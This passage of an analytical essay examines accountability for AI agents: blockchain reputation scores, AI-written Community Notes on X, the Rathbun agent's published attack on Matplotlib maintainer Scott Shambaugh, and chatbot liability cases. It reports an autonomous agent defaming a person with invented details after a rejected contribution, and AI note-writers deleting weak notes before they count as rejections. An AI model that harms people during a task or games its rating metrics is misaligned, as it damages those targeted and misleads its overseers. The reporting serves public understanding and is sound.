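The ratings also have no common scale. Under the same label, some reviewers score out of five and others out of 100, and some reviewers enter an agent's revenue in dollars. A single extreme entry can outweigh all the rest. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and the software would accept a rating of about −155,000, which would bring that average down to zero. Xiong and colleagues also looked at agents registered on more than one blockchain and found no significant correlation between their scores on different blockchains, which is hard to explain if the scores measure how good an agent is.

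Reviewers can correct the record by withdrawing a rating, and the withdrawal stays visible. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) found no withdrawals among 980 early ratings from 197 accounts. Owners can also transfer an agent's identity, so a name that has lasted for years can pass to a stranger who wants to use its good record to commit a single fraud.

The designers warn in their specification that an average over all reviewers is open to Sybil manipulation, and they never claimed that it measured trustworthiness. They tell users to choose which reviewers to count, and they expected other services to rate the reviewers. It is reasonable to argue that the registry shouldn't be judged as a finished product, but that doesn't help anyone who has to choose an agent today. The reviewer-rating services did not exist when Xiong and colleagues looked, and the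 registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of the three blockchains. After taking into account comments on their findings from the team behind the standard, Xiong and colleagues still conclude that the ratings cannot serve as a signal of trust as they stand.

Registrations have continued to grow regardless. The updated version of *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts 530,266 registrations across 16 blockchains but describes the economic activity behind the new standards as limited.

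### The price of a name that sticks

The most direct remedy is to verify the person or company behind each account. A cheat who returns under a new name then has to show the same identity documents, and a court knows whom to summon. But every honest seller must also hand documents to somebody who may lose or misuse them, and people without the right papers cannot sell at all. A postcard dealer might accept that, but for someone who publishes claims about a government or an employer, being identifiable can be dangerous even when the claims are true. The same choice between verification and anonymity arises with anonymous AI accounts on X, and with an AI agent that published an attack on a stranger while its operator stayed hidden.

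Friedman and Resnick suggest preserving more privacy by giving each trader a free pseudonym that cannot be replaced, and they describe how to implement this with standard encryption. Other traders would see a lasting record without learning whose it was. Somebody would still have to make sure that nobody got two pseudonyms, and an honest trader who began badly could never start over.

Identity checks fail if there is no principal to find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there is nobody to sue. The paper draws on maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for damage when the owner is out of reach. It argues that the law could similarly treat such an agent as a legal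 person, without having to believe it is conscious. The agent would have a fixed address in an official register or a cryptographic identity system, and courts could seize its operating capital.

The comparison with seizing a ship is appealing but incomplete. A ship in port cannot be copied, and it is worth roughly the same the day after an accident. An agent's software and money can both be moved elsewhere within minutes. A cryptographic address protects privacy, but if new addresses are free, it is just another disposable pseudonym. Seizure would work reliably only if someone else already held the agent's capital as a deposit, which would exclude agents without capital.

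Deposits can cost honest newcomers less than distrust does. In the third row of the table, a new name earns 9.9, and honesty is more profitable than cheating only if cheating would gain a seller no more than 1.9. If a seller could gain 10 by cheating, buyers could deter it by distrusting newcomers until a new name earned only 9, which would cost each honest newcomer 0.9 per period. A forfeitable deposit of 8.1 would also deter it. If tying up money costs 3% per period, the deposit would cost an honest seller about 0.24 per period. But the seller would need most of a period's income in advance, and established sellers would have to pay the deposit too.

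In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose basing the size of an agent's deposit on the evidence about its past work. Their system, which is still only a design, would keep separate records for each kind of work and give more weight to results that experts had checked. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs but only ten security audits, which were checked by automated scanners. Another has done 30 audits under expert review. When a client needs an audit of software that handles $10 million, the second agent puts up a standard deposit, and the first must put up a larger one or lose the job. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that requiring larger deposits from agents without a record may keep out legitimate ones. They mention low-risk trial tasks as an alternative, which would demand less of newcomers. They also note that verification can reduce privacy,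 because somebody has to inspect work that may be confidential. Techniques that hide the details tend to be slow or to weaken the verification.

*AgentValve* instead tries to make false names useless. Trust passes between agents along links of limited capacity, so an operator who invents a thousand accounts behind one link gets no more trust from honest agents than before. No one has to prove who they are. But an honest newcomer presumably needs someone established to open a link, and finding that person may be as hard as finding a first customer.

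Any deposit gives power to whoever decides when a seller forfeits it. A dispute over postcards is fairly easy to settle, since the buyer can photograph them and the arbiter can read the listing. Deciding whether a columnist has misrepresented a minister's record is much harder. If speakers had to put up money before making claims like that, and lost it whenever an arbiter disagreed, many would probably do what the Italian politicians did and make fewer claims that could be checked.

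## AI accounts that write Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, restricts AI accounts that publish claims, and does so without taking a deposit or appointing an arbiter. On Community Notes, its fact-checking system, volunteers write short notes that correct other people's posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. AI accounts have also been able to write notes since September 2025, but only humans can rate them. An AI account must earn the right to submit notes, and if raters reject enough of them, it can soon submit very few.

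A published note can do real damage to the person it corrects, even when the note's writer has nothing to lose. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

### Fifty test notes and a daily limit

All six people who wrote that paper work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which runs the system, so they know the rules well and have an interest in defending them. An operator first registers an X account with a verified email address and phone number. The account then writes test notes, and software checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a check for harassment and abuse. A model trained on past ratings predicts whether people would find each note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims and avoids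 opinion. At least 30% of the test notes must score above a level that 80% of approved notes exceed, and no more than 30% may score below a level that 95% of approved notes exceed.

None of these checks establishes whether a note is true, and few applicants fail them. Of 65 accounts that started the process, 32 published a note for rating, 15 passed but published nothing, 13 never wrote 50 notes, and five failed the helpfulness check.

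An admitted AI account can write notes only on posts that X sends it, while human contributors can write about any post at any time. X sends posts that users have flagged, either with a request button or indirectly, for instance by asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day, each with several requests. The largest has about 24,000 a day, and only accounts with a good record can use it.

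Raters see the note labelled as AI-written. They mark it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can add reasons. In practice, a note needs at least ten ratings before X will display it and at least five before X will class it as unhelpful. Until then it stays in a queue called "needs more ratings", which most notes never leave.

Raters' verdicts determine how many notes an AI account may write. The limit depends on the account's hit rate, which is the number of its recent notes that raters approved minus the number they rejected, divided by the total number of its recent notes. If raters approve 15 of an account's last 100 notes, reject three and leave the rest undecided, its hit rate is 12% and it may write about 110 notes a day.

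| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

The limit rises steeply with the hit rate. An account can add a net five helpful notes a day at a hit rate of 10%, and 100 at 20%.

Bad notes can quickly cut an account's daily limit, even if its earlier record was good. If raters rejected three of the last five notes on which they reached a verdict, the account may write only five a day. If they rejected eight of the last ten, it may write only two. On eBay, by contrast, one complaint barely lowered a score built on 2,000 sales. Relying on recent notes suits software particularly well, because a developer can replace the model behind an account overnight. If the new model writes worse notes, the account will soon lose the privileges it earned with the old one.

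The penalty is also short. Even the lowest limit leaves the account two notes a day, and if raters reach a verdict on one note in five, a run of good notes could lift the restriction within about a week. An operator can also delete notes that are doing badly. As the published rules read, a deleted note counts towards the total but not as a rejection, so it lowers the hit rate less and can't trigger the emergency limits. The company's own AI writer checks its ratings every minute and sometimes deletes a note after only three. It is a bit like retracting a paper when the first complaints arrive. The practice saves volunteers' time, but it leaves the account with fewer rejections than its notes would have earned. (Miller and colleagues allow for this by counting deleted notes as low-quality ones when they compare writers.)

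Whether a lower limit on how many notes an account can write is a sanction in the philosophers' sense depends on whether a sanction has to be bad for the account. Either way, the limit works as selection, because readers see fewer notes from accounts that raters have found unhelpful.

### A note that 90% of raters like

If X simply counted votes, the larger political camp could approve whatever it liked. The scoring model avoids this by separating a note's general helpfulness from its appeal to one side. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, describe how it works. The model counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating roughly as follows:

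predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The software uses only the ratings, and calculates the numbers that best reproduce them. People who tend to like the same notes get similar viewpoint numbers. On X, these numbers correspond fairly closely to politics, with negative numbers on the left and positive ones on the right. X displays a note if its helpfulness exceeds a threshold that X sets.

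For a small example, suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the baseline is 0.3. Every rater is equally lenient, so leniency drops out, and everyone's viewpoint is either −1 (left) or +1 (right). Forty people rate a note. All 36 on the left find it helpful and all four on the right don't. If the note's helpfulness is *h* and its viewpoint is *v*, the model has to satisfy

0.3 + *h* − *v* = 1 for the left, and 0.3 + *h* + *v* = 0 for the right.

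Adding the two gives *h* = 0.2, and then *v* = −0.5. In the model, the note's politics account for most of its popularity, and the note stays hidden even though 90% of raters liked it.

Twenty people from each side rate another note, and 16 on each side find it helpful. The average rating is 0.8 on both sides, so *v* is zero and *h* is 0.5. X displays this note, although a smaller share of raters find it helpful.

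According to *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a separate filter keeps notes with one-sided support in the queue in case people from the other side approve them later, so the hidden note would not count as rejected.

### Better than humans, or worse?

Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker of MIT built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used Grok to search the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to decide whether a post needed a note and, if so, to write it. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

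X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. Yet the average AI note got a larger share of "helpful" ratings from every political group than the average human note did.

| Raters | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

The two results are compatible because the AI usually arrived late. It could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, and where both kinds of writer had covered a post, 66% of the human notes came first. The median AI note got 22 ratings and the median human note got 51. The scoring model pulls every note's helpfulness towards zero, and it takes many ratings to overcome the pull. If, say, the pull is as strong as eight ratings, a note that deserves 0.5 scores

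0.5 × 22/30 ≈ 0.37 with 22 ratings, and 0.5 × 51/59 ≈ 0.43 with 51.

With a threshold of 0.4, X would display a note if it came early but hide the same note if it came late. Li and Bakker found that, among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed 27.9% of those written by the AI and 27.0% of those written by humans.

The AI notes still scored modestly higher, 0.21 to 0.18, when the scores were recalculated using only people who had rated every note on a post. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were identical 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the remaining cases. If every post counts equally, the AI note had the higher official score in only 46% of pairs, which is close to a tie.

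AI accounts look far better in Spence Purnell's study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, which covered all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the 31,464 AI notes and 8.9% of the 392,451 human ones. Among notes that reached a verdict, raters approved 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes.

But Purnell's two groups wrote about different posts. Suppose X displays 20% of notes on prominent posts and 5% of notes on obscure ones, whoever writes them. If humans write 25% of their notes on prominent posts, X will display 8.75% of their notes overall. If AI accounts write 90% of theirs on prominent posts, X will display 18.5%. The AI's rate is then about twice as high, although its notes are no better. These numbers are invented, but a difference in the choice of posts probably explains much of the gap Purnell found. When humans wrote about the posts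 that Li and Bakker's AI had chosen, X displayed 18.0% of their notes too.

Purnell also counted an account as AI only if it had joined through the official programme. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a bot outside the programme that had written more than 50,000 notes in a year, mostly warnings about deceptive websites, so some of the notes Purnell counted as human probably came from software. The report's own analysis of the programme's first two months found that raters who had reached a verdict approved AI notes about as often as human ones.

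The best-supported finding is that raters reject AI notes less often than human ones. They rejected 1.1% of AI notes and 4.1% of human notes in Li and Bakker's sample, and 2.3% and 4.1% in Purnell's. AI notes may be somewhat better, or raters may just find them less annoying, since they were less likely to call them argumentative or biased.

None of these researchers is entirely detached. Li and Bakker evaluated their own AI note writer. They thank three members of the Community Notes team for discussions, and had earlier written *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) with those three and others. That paper proposed the current system, in which AI may write notes but only humans rate them. Purnell argues from his results that Congress should keep the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. But X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring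 code, so anyone who suspects bias in these studies can rerun the analyses.

### Whose bots are they?

In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes X displayed. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, counted the notes and concluded that power over fact-checking had passed to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes at X, replied that people clearly valued the AI notes.

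The hobbyists may have had less of that power than it seemed. Miller and colleagues report that the company's own AI, the Community Writer, used several accounts to produce 52% of the notes on display between 2 and 29 June. Unless much changed in a few weeks, much of what Indicator counted in May was probably the platform's own work. SpaceXAI has since published the Community Writer's code, which lists the accounts it uses.

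Miller and colleagues say the company's AI writer gets no special treatment. It receives posts through the same public channel as other AI accounts, faces the same limits and needs the same approval from human raters. It accounts for 52% of displayed notes but only 22% of ratings, which suggests it uses raters' time well, partly because it avoids posts that are unlikely to earn a displayed note and deletes its own weak notes early. Still, the same company sets the rules, runs the most prolific writer and wrote the study that found it effective.

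The AI accounts' effect on human participation is less clear. Since they arrived, the number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86%. Among posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had no note by a human, even an unsuccessful one. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. They may be right, but people might also give up if a bot nearly always writes a note before they do. Purnell found that humans wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month up to March, which suggests that the bots had not yet driven them away. Indicator's *Grok, is this true* raises the concern that AI writers will weaken people's reasons to contribute. If the people who leave also stop rating notes, the AI accounts will lose the only forum that judges them.

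### What the raters can and can't tell

Raters have kept some embarrassing mistakes off the site. CJR quotes an AI note from autumn 2025 saying that an incident had happened after Donald Trump's presidency ended in January 2021. Another AI note called the sitting president a private citizen.

Their verdicts also help developers improve their software. Before submitting a note, the Community Writer compares it with its 100 latest approved notes and 100 latest failures to avoid repeating mistakes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes another process X has been testing, in which an AI drafts a note and human contributors then rate it and suggest changes. Neither process requires the AI to care about being wrong.

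However, raters judge whether a note is helpful, which is not quite the same as whether it is true. When Li and Bakker's raters found fault with a note, they called it incorrect about as often for AI notes (24.0%) as for human ones (22.6%), and the difference could be due to chance. They were more likely to praise the AI notes for their sources and neutral language, but a false note can have both. Li and Bakker, Purnell, and Miller and colleagues all measured success by ratings, without having fact-checkers verify the notes independently. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that 97% of a sample of notes on Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but that study predates the AI writers.

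Agreement between opponents is a useful sign of accuracy because the other side will usually object to a partisan falsehood. But both sides can believe the same falsehood, and requiring agreement hides true notes that one side strongly dislikes. The prospect of a higher limit gives AI accounts a reason to avoid such notes. The Community Writer learns from what people previously found helpful and skips posts on which it predicts no note will succeed. The expert in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model had a similar incentive to predict whatever her audience already expected. AI accounts still write about contentious subjects, though. In Purnell's data, X displayed 15.8% of their notes on politics and 5.7% of the human ones, but here too the AI and human notes were on different posts, which limits the comparison.

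The raters may also be less independent of the writers than they appear. The Community Writer runs on versions of Grok, so a rater who asks Grok whether a Community Writer note is accurate is in effect asking the model that wrote it. Human note writers also use Grok, and 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's sample linked to Grok's posts.

Some notes are true but unnecessary. When raters found fault with an AI note, they said it wasn't needed 36.6% of the time, compared with 25.7% for human notes on the same posts. Purnell gives the example of an AI that correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

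Assuming a minute and a half per rating, Purnell estimates that volunteers spent 43,100 hours rating AI notes in seven months, including 6,900 hours rating notes as unnecessary. Even so, 71.5% of AI notes still had no verdict. He calculates that if enough people rated 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings, they would approve about 6,190 of them. This is surely too optimistic, because he assumes that neglected notes are as good as the ones people chose to rate. Contributors can skip a note that they don't find helpful, so a lack of ratings may often reflect mild disapproval. Participants in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) also complained of uneven quality, possible bias and slow publication.

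A false note can do harm before raters have decided on it. In October 2025 MSNBC posted a video of large crowds in Boston at one of the "No Kings" protests. An AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that wrongly said the footage was from 2017. The system worked as designed, in that raters never approved the note and X never displayed it to the public. But contributors could see it, and screenshots circulated publicly. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them, which he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. The account eventually admitted the mistake and posted a picture of its false note, but many people who had seen the screenshots probably never saw the correction.

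### The man behind one bot

CJR's report names the bot that made this mistake but no person behind it. Zesty Walnut Grackle is an alias, as are the names of human contributors, but the bot's record is public. Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* credited it with 174 helpful notes out of 1,143, compared with 105 out of 443 for the human in second place, who had a larger share of notes succeed. The record doesn't show who built the bot, who pays for it or what they want.

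X has at least an email address and phone number for each operator, so a new name is somewhat harder to get there than on an open blockchain registry. But one operator can run several accounts, as both SpaceXAI and Li and Bakker did, and the public may never learn that the accounts' records belong to the same operator. Purnell worries that a few unknown operators could game the system or consistently slant its corrections. The scoring model would catch an openly partisan note, but it would be less likely to catch a bot that wrote only fair and accurate notes about one party's mistakes.

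Other operators have identified themselves. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Nathan Young (2025) claims that his bot wrote the first AI note that X displayed. He links to the bot's code, prints the instructions he gave it, and names its funders, including the investor Jaan Tallinn. He also thanks two members of the Community Notes team for their support. He calls the bot "mediocre" and admits that it had been proposing far too many bad notes. It tended to say that something hadn't happened after seeing only a few search results, so he told it never to mention a lack of evidence unless a source did. He also added filters for sarcasm and trivial corrections.

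X was also limiting how often the bot could post because it had not yet written many good notes. That may have been reason enough for Young to fix the bot, but he had others. He hoped to raise money for an organisation to continue the work, and he told readers, "I hope to earn your respect." He could lose that respect if the bot kept getting things wrong, even if its hit rate stayed high. Anyone who wants to know why the bot made a particular claim can ask Young, who has already discussed its faults in public.

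But Purnell's stake depends on people connecting him with the bot. Most people who see one of its notes under a post will never read his essay, and X's public data identify note writers only by pseudonym. He suggests that X could reward AI operators for being open about their work, or require them to be. He mainly wants someone to be able to replace a productive bot if its operator disappears, but the same disclosure would tell the target of a false note whom to complain to.

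## An AI agent's attack on a software maintainer, and company chatbots in court

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh's role includes accepting or declining code changes that strangers propose. The agent's operator was unknown, so he did not know whom to complain to. A company with a chatbot on its own website is much easier to find, and courts in Canada and Germany have held such companies responsible for what their chatbots said.

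### A declined contribution

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI system a personality and leave it to act on the internet with little supervision. The agent proposed replacing one function with a faster one in three places in Matplotlib's code. In its second post about the incident, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), it said the change cut the running time by 36%, from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18.

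Shambaugh closed the request on Tuesday 10 February. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts, that Matplotlib accepts new code only if a human who understands the changes is involved. He had also set this task aside for beginners after finding the possible improvement himself. He says writing it up took longer than making the change would have.

The agent then researched his record and published an article of about 1,100 words on its blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In it, the agent claimed that he was insecure, felt threatened by a machine that could do his work, and was protecting his "little fiefdom". It also posted a link to the article in the public discussion of its request and, according to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026), added, "Judge the code, not the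 coder."

The agent was right that Shambaugh had closed the request because an AI agent had made it. (The maintainers later decided that the gain in speed depended too much on the machine, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.) But the agent had no evidence for the motives it attributed to him, and he says it left out context and presented invented details as fact.

Shambaugh politely told the agent in the same discussion that whoever had deployed it was responsible for its conduct. *I really like Scott Shambaugh’s response on the pull request* reproduces his reply. On Wednesday the agent published an apology, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026). It conceded that its response had been "personal and unfair" and promised to read projects' policies before contributing. It then kept proposing changes to other people's software.

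### "You respond, dont ask me"

Shambaugh asked the agent's operator to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. While he waited, a reader named Robert Lehmann showed him how to reconstruct the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts Matplotlib's code. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack after the first eight. This pattern is good evidence that software was doing the work, though a person could have sent it instructions during that time.

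The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the episode a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. It also switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything it did. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said the only instruction given when complaints arrived was to "act more professional".

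The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These estimates rest partly on the word of the operator, who had an obvious reason to play down their own part. Whether the agent acted on its own is important for anyone studying how AI agents behave, but it matters less for deciding who should answer for the article. Even if the agent did act on its own, the operator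 had set it up to publish without reading what it wrote.

The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and its GitHub account then became inactive. He had found clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them because he did not want to start a witch hunt. The operator therefore lost the experiment but did not lose money or reputation, at least under their real name.

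### What a public, signed and correctable attack did for its target

Because the article was public, Shambaugh could read it and reply the same day. Anyone who followed the agent's link could compare its account with the original discussion. But a day later the article was on the first page of Google's results for his name, he told WTOP in *Are you ready for AI to defame you online* (2026). About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally when people had linked to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. He also had advantages that most targets would lack. He knew how these agents worked, and he had several free hours and his own blog.

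Shambaugh worried that an employer's AI might find the article and treat it as a fair account of him. When he asked chatbots to research the affair, they often stopped partway, which he attributed to their safety filters. Readers of his blog suggested that Claude, at least, stopped because people had filled the agent's pages with a piece of text that makes it refuse to continue. If so, chatbots may not refuse when asked about the next person an agent attacks.

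The agent signed its blog with the same name it used on GitHub, so he and Lehmann could connect the attack with the rest of its activity, and other maintainers could recognise it and decline its code. But the name did not lead them to a person behind the agent. A reader pointed out that it resembled the name of Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist at the Smithsonian Institution who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943.

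GitHub's terms make the holder of an automated account responsible for what it does and require a valid email address, but they don't specify whether the holder has to answer inquiries. The Register wrote to the Gmail address associated with the account and had received no reply when it published. Bovens's definition of accountability requires someone to have to explain what was done, and for six days nobody had to, although the terms made the account holder responsible throughout.

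The article could be corrected too, but Shambaugh did most of the useful correcting himself. The agent apologized without withdrawing any particular claim or identifying the details it had invented. It could have posted the same apology for an equally rude article with no factual errors. The article may also have stayed online. The Register reported that someone had removed it, while Shambaugh treats its survival after the apology as a sign that no human was supervising the blog.

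### Invented quotations at Ars Technica

The technology news site Ars Technica then published an article about the affair that quoted Shambaugh saying things he had never said or written. Nobody from the site had contacted him. Shambaugh guessed that someone had asked a chatbot for quotations from his blog, which blocks AI tools, and that the chatbot had made some up when it could not open the page. He asked for a correction and an explanation.

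Ars withdrew the article, admitted that AI had generated the quotations and published a statement, which drew more than 1,300 comments. Its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility. The reporter and the site both had something to lose. The reporter covers AI for a living, answers to an employer, and will want readers and sources to believe future articles. Ars depends on readers who could go elsewhere. One of them wrote under Shambaugh's post that the affair had ended their trust in anything the site published, especially quotations.

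Shambaugh sees this as the system working. He was angry about the quotations, but he knew whom to ask, and readers knew whom to blame. The correction was still imperfect. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) quotes the retraction notice as saying the story "did not meet our standards". Shambaugh asked Ars to restore the text and state the specific reason, because he feared that people would otherwise think the agent's attack had never happened.

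Language models seem to have produced the false material in both cases. Ars could be held accountable because the article put a person's career and a company's business at risk. The agent had no career, and its operator had stayed anonymous.

In a later comment, the agent argued that a boss can correct or dismiss an employee, but an operator can do little to an agent except add a line to its instructions. This is wrong, because an operator can switch an agent off. That probably does not punish the agent, for the same reasons that retraining a chatbot does not, but it does stop the agent from attacking other maintainers.

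### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told him he could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on his ticket, even if he had already travelled. It also linked to the airline's real policy, which did not allow the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to pay. One of its employees later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

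Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

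Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other.

Moffatt won his claim of negligent misrepresentation, which required the tribunal to find that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's information was misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that he had reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

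Air Canada lost because the tribunal found that it had not taken reasonable care, although the tribunal had little evidence of how the airline had built or tested the chatbot and seems to have inferred carelessness largely from the chatbot's error. The ruling therefore closely resembles strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. But a small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, and an airline that could show extensive testing might do better.

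In 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, also held a company responsible for what its website chatbot had said. A higher court's decision should carry more weight than a small-claims ruling, but one of the two rulings is under appeal, so the law may not be settled yet.

### When the false claim is about somebody else

The chatbot misled Moffatt directly, whereas defamation harms a person's reputation because other people believe a false claim. In 2023 Fred Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it told him that the plaintiffs had accused a radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the case, and he sued OpenAI in Georgia.

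The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and Riehl had good reason to doubt the answer. He soon established that the claim was false and never published it. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent and had suffered no recoverable loss. It thought that holding OpenAI liable just for running a system that can make mistakes, however careful the company had been, would amount to strict liability.

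The warnings helped OpenAI, whereas the correct page had not helped Air Canada. But the more important difference may be that Moffatt believed the chatbot and Riehl did not, so a disclaimer alone may not protect a company from liability. A false claim that many people read and believe would be harder for a company to defend.

Courts can also act before deciding who should pay. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, after Grok's account on X made a false claim about how a German campaign group, Campact, was funded. Such an order aims to stop the company from repeating the claim, which may help the victim more than damages years later. Other cases end in a settlement, which solves one person's problem but leaves no ruling for others to rely on. In 2025 Meta settled with Robby Starbuck, an American activist who had sued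 because its chatbot falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

Shambaugh would face two obstacles if he sued. Many of the agent's worst remarks, such as that he was insecure, are closer to opinion than to fact, and American law largely protects opinion. He would also have to find the operator. An American claimant can sue an unknown "John Doe" and ask the court to make companies such as GitHub or Google disclose what they know about an account. Many courts first require some evidence that the claim is serious, so that companies cannot use weak lawsuits to unmask their critics. The records might still lead only to another false name.

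### What a lawsuit adds, and whom it misses

Damage to Air Canada's reputation would not have repaid Moffatt. If thousands of travellers had read about his case and switched airlines, the company would have suffered far more than it did at the tribunal, but he would still have been $650.88 short. A lawsuit can compensate one person whether or not anyone else cares about the claim. A lawsuit also puts pressure on a company to explain itself, because the court can decide the case without hearing from it. By contrast, the agent's operator ignored Shambaugh's requests for days and then answered only the questions they wanted to.

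But lawsuits do little to deter small errors, because few people will spend months trying to recover a few hundred dollars. Suppose a chatbot's false statement costs each of 1,000 customers $650, and ten of them bring successful claims. The customers have lost $650,000, but the company pays only $6,500. If checking the chatbot's answers would have cost $50,000, a company that considered only its own costs would not check them. Group lawsuits, where the law allows them, can narrow the gap between what customers lose and what the company pays. German consumer associations can also seek a court order against a misleading business practice without finding a customer who lost money.

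Some false claims give no one obvious grounds to sue. If an AI account misdates a famine or invents a statistic about crime, a million people may be slightly misinformed, but none of them could show a loss that a court would recognise. Other people have to correct such errors through fact-checks, Community Notes or retractions.

Lawsuits also cannot reach an operator nobody can identify. Shambaugh wants laws that require AI agents to be identified as such and traceable to their owners, and that make operators liable. He wants platforms to enforce these laws. Such rules face the same objections as identity checks for online sellers.

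### The case against strict liability

A good argument for strict liability is that someone harmed by a chatbot cannot see how the company trained or tested it, and so may be unable to prove that the company was careless. The company can measure its chatbot's error rate, buy insurance, and raise its prices to cover the claims. It also earns money from the chatbot's answers, so it seems fair for it to pay for the harm that bad ones cause.

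A company that had to pay for all the harm its chatbot did would still collect only a little of the good. Suppose an answer about a named person is worth $2 to the user on average and earns the company 10 cents. If one answer in 100 is false and does $50 of damage, the average answer causes 50 cents of harm. People as a whole are better off with these answers, but a company that had to pay for all the harm would lose an average of 40 cents on each one, and it would probably stop its chatbot from discussing anyone by name. Users would then lose true information about politicians and doctors as well as false accusations. Similarly, when Congress raised the penalty for optimistic ratings, the rating agencies lowered the ratings of doubtful borrowers.

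Strict liability could also make a company pay for somebody else's trick. Thomas Germain's hot-dog story was harmless, but a person with worse intentions could plant a lie about a rival. Under the strictest version of the rule, the chatbot's owner would owe the rival damages even after taking every sensible precaution. Large companies could insure against this, but a volunteer who runs a small chatbot might have to shut it down.

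A strict liability rule for AI defamation would also face a challenge under American law. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not make publishers liable for defamation without some fault, such as negligence. It is not settled whether this protects a chatbot's output.

These objections are much weaker when a company's chatbot describes the company's own prices and policies. The company set them and can have the chatbot quote them word for word, so if it chooses to let the chatbot improvise, it should pay for the mistakes. For claims about strangers, a duty to take reasonable care and to act quickly once somebody reports an error would probably do less damage to useful speech. A user's complaint would then have legal force instead of producing only an apology from the chatbot.

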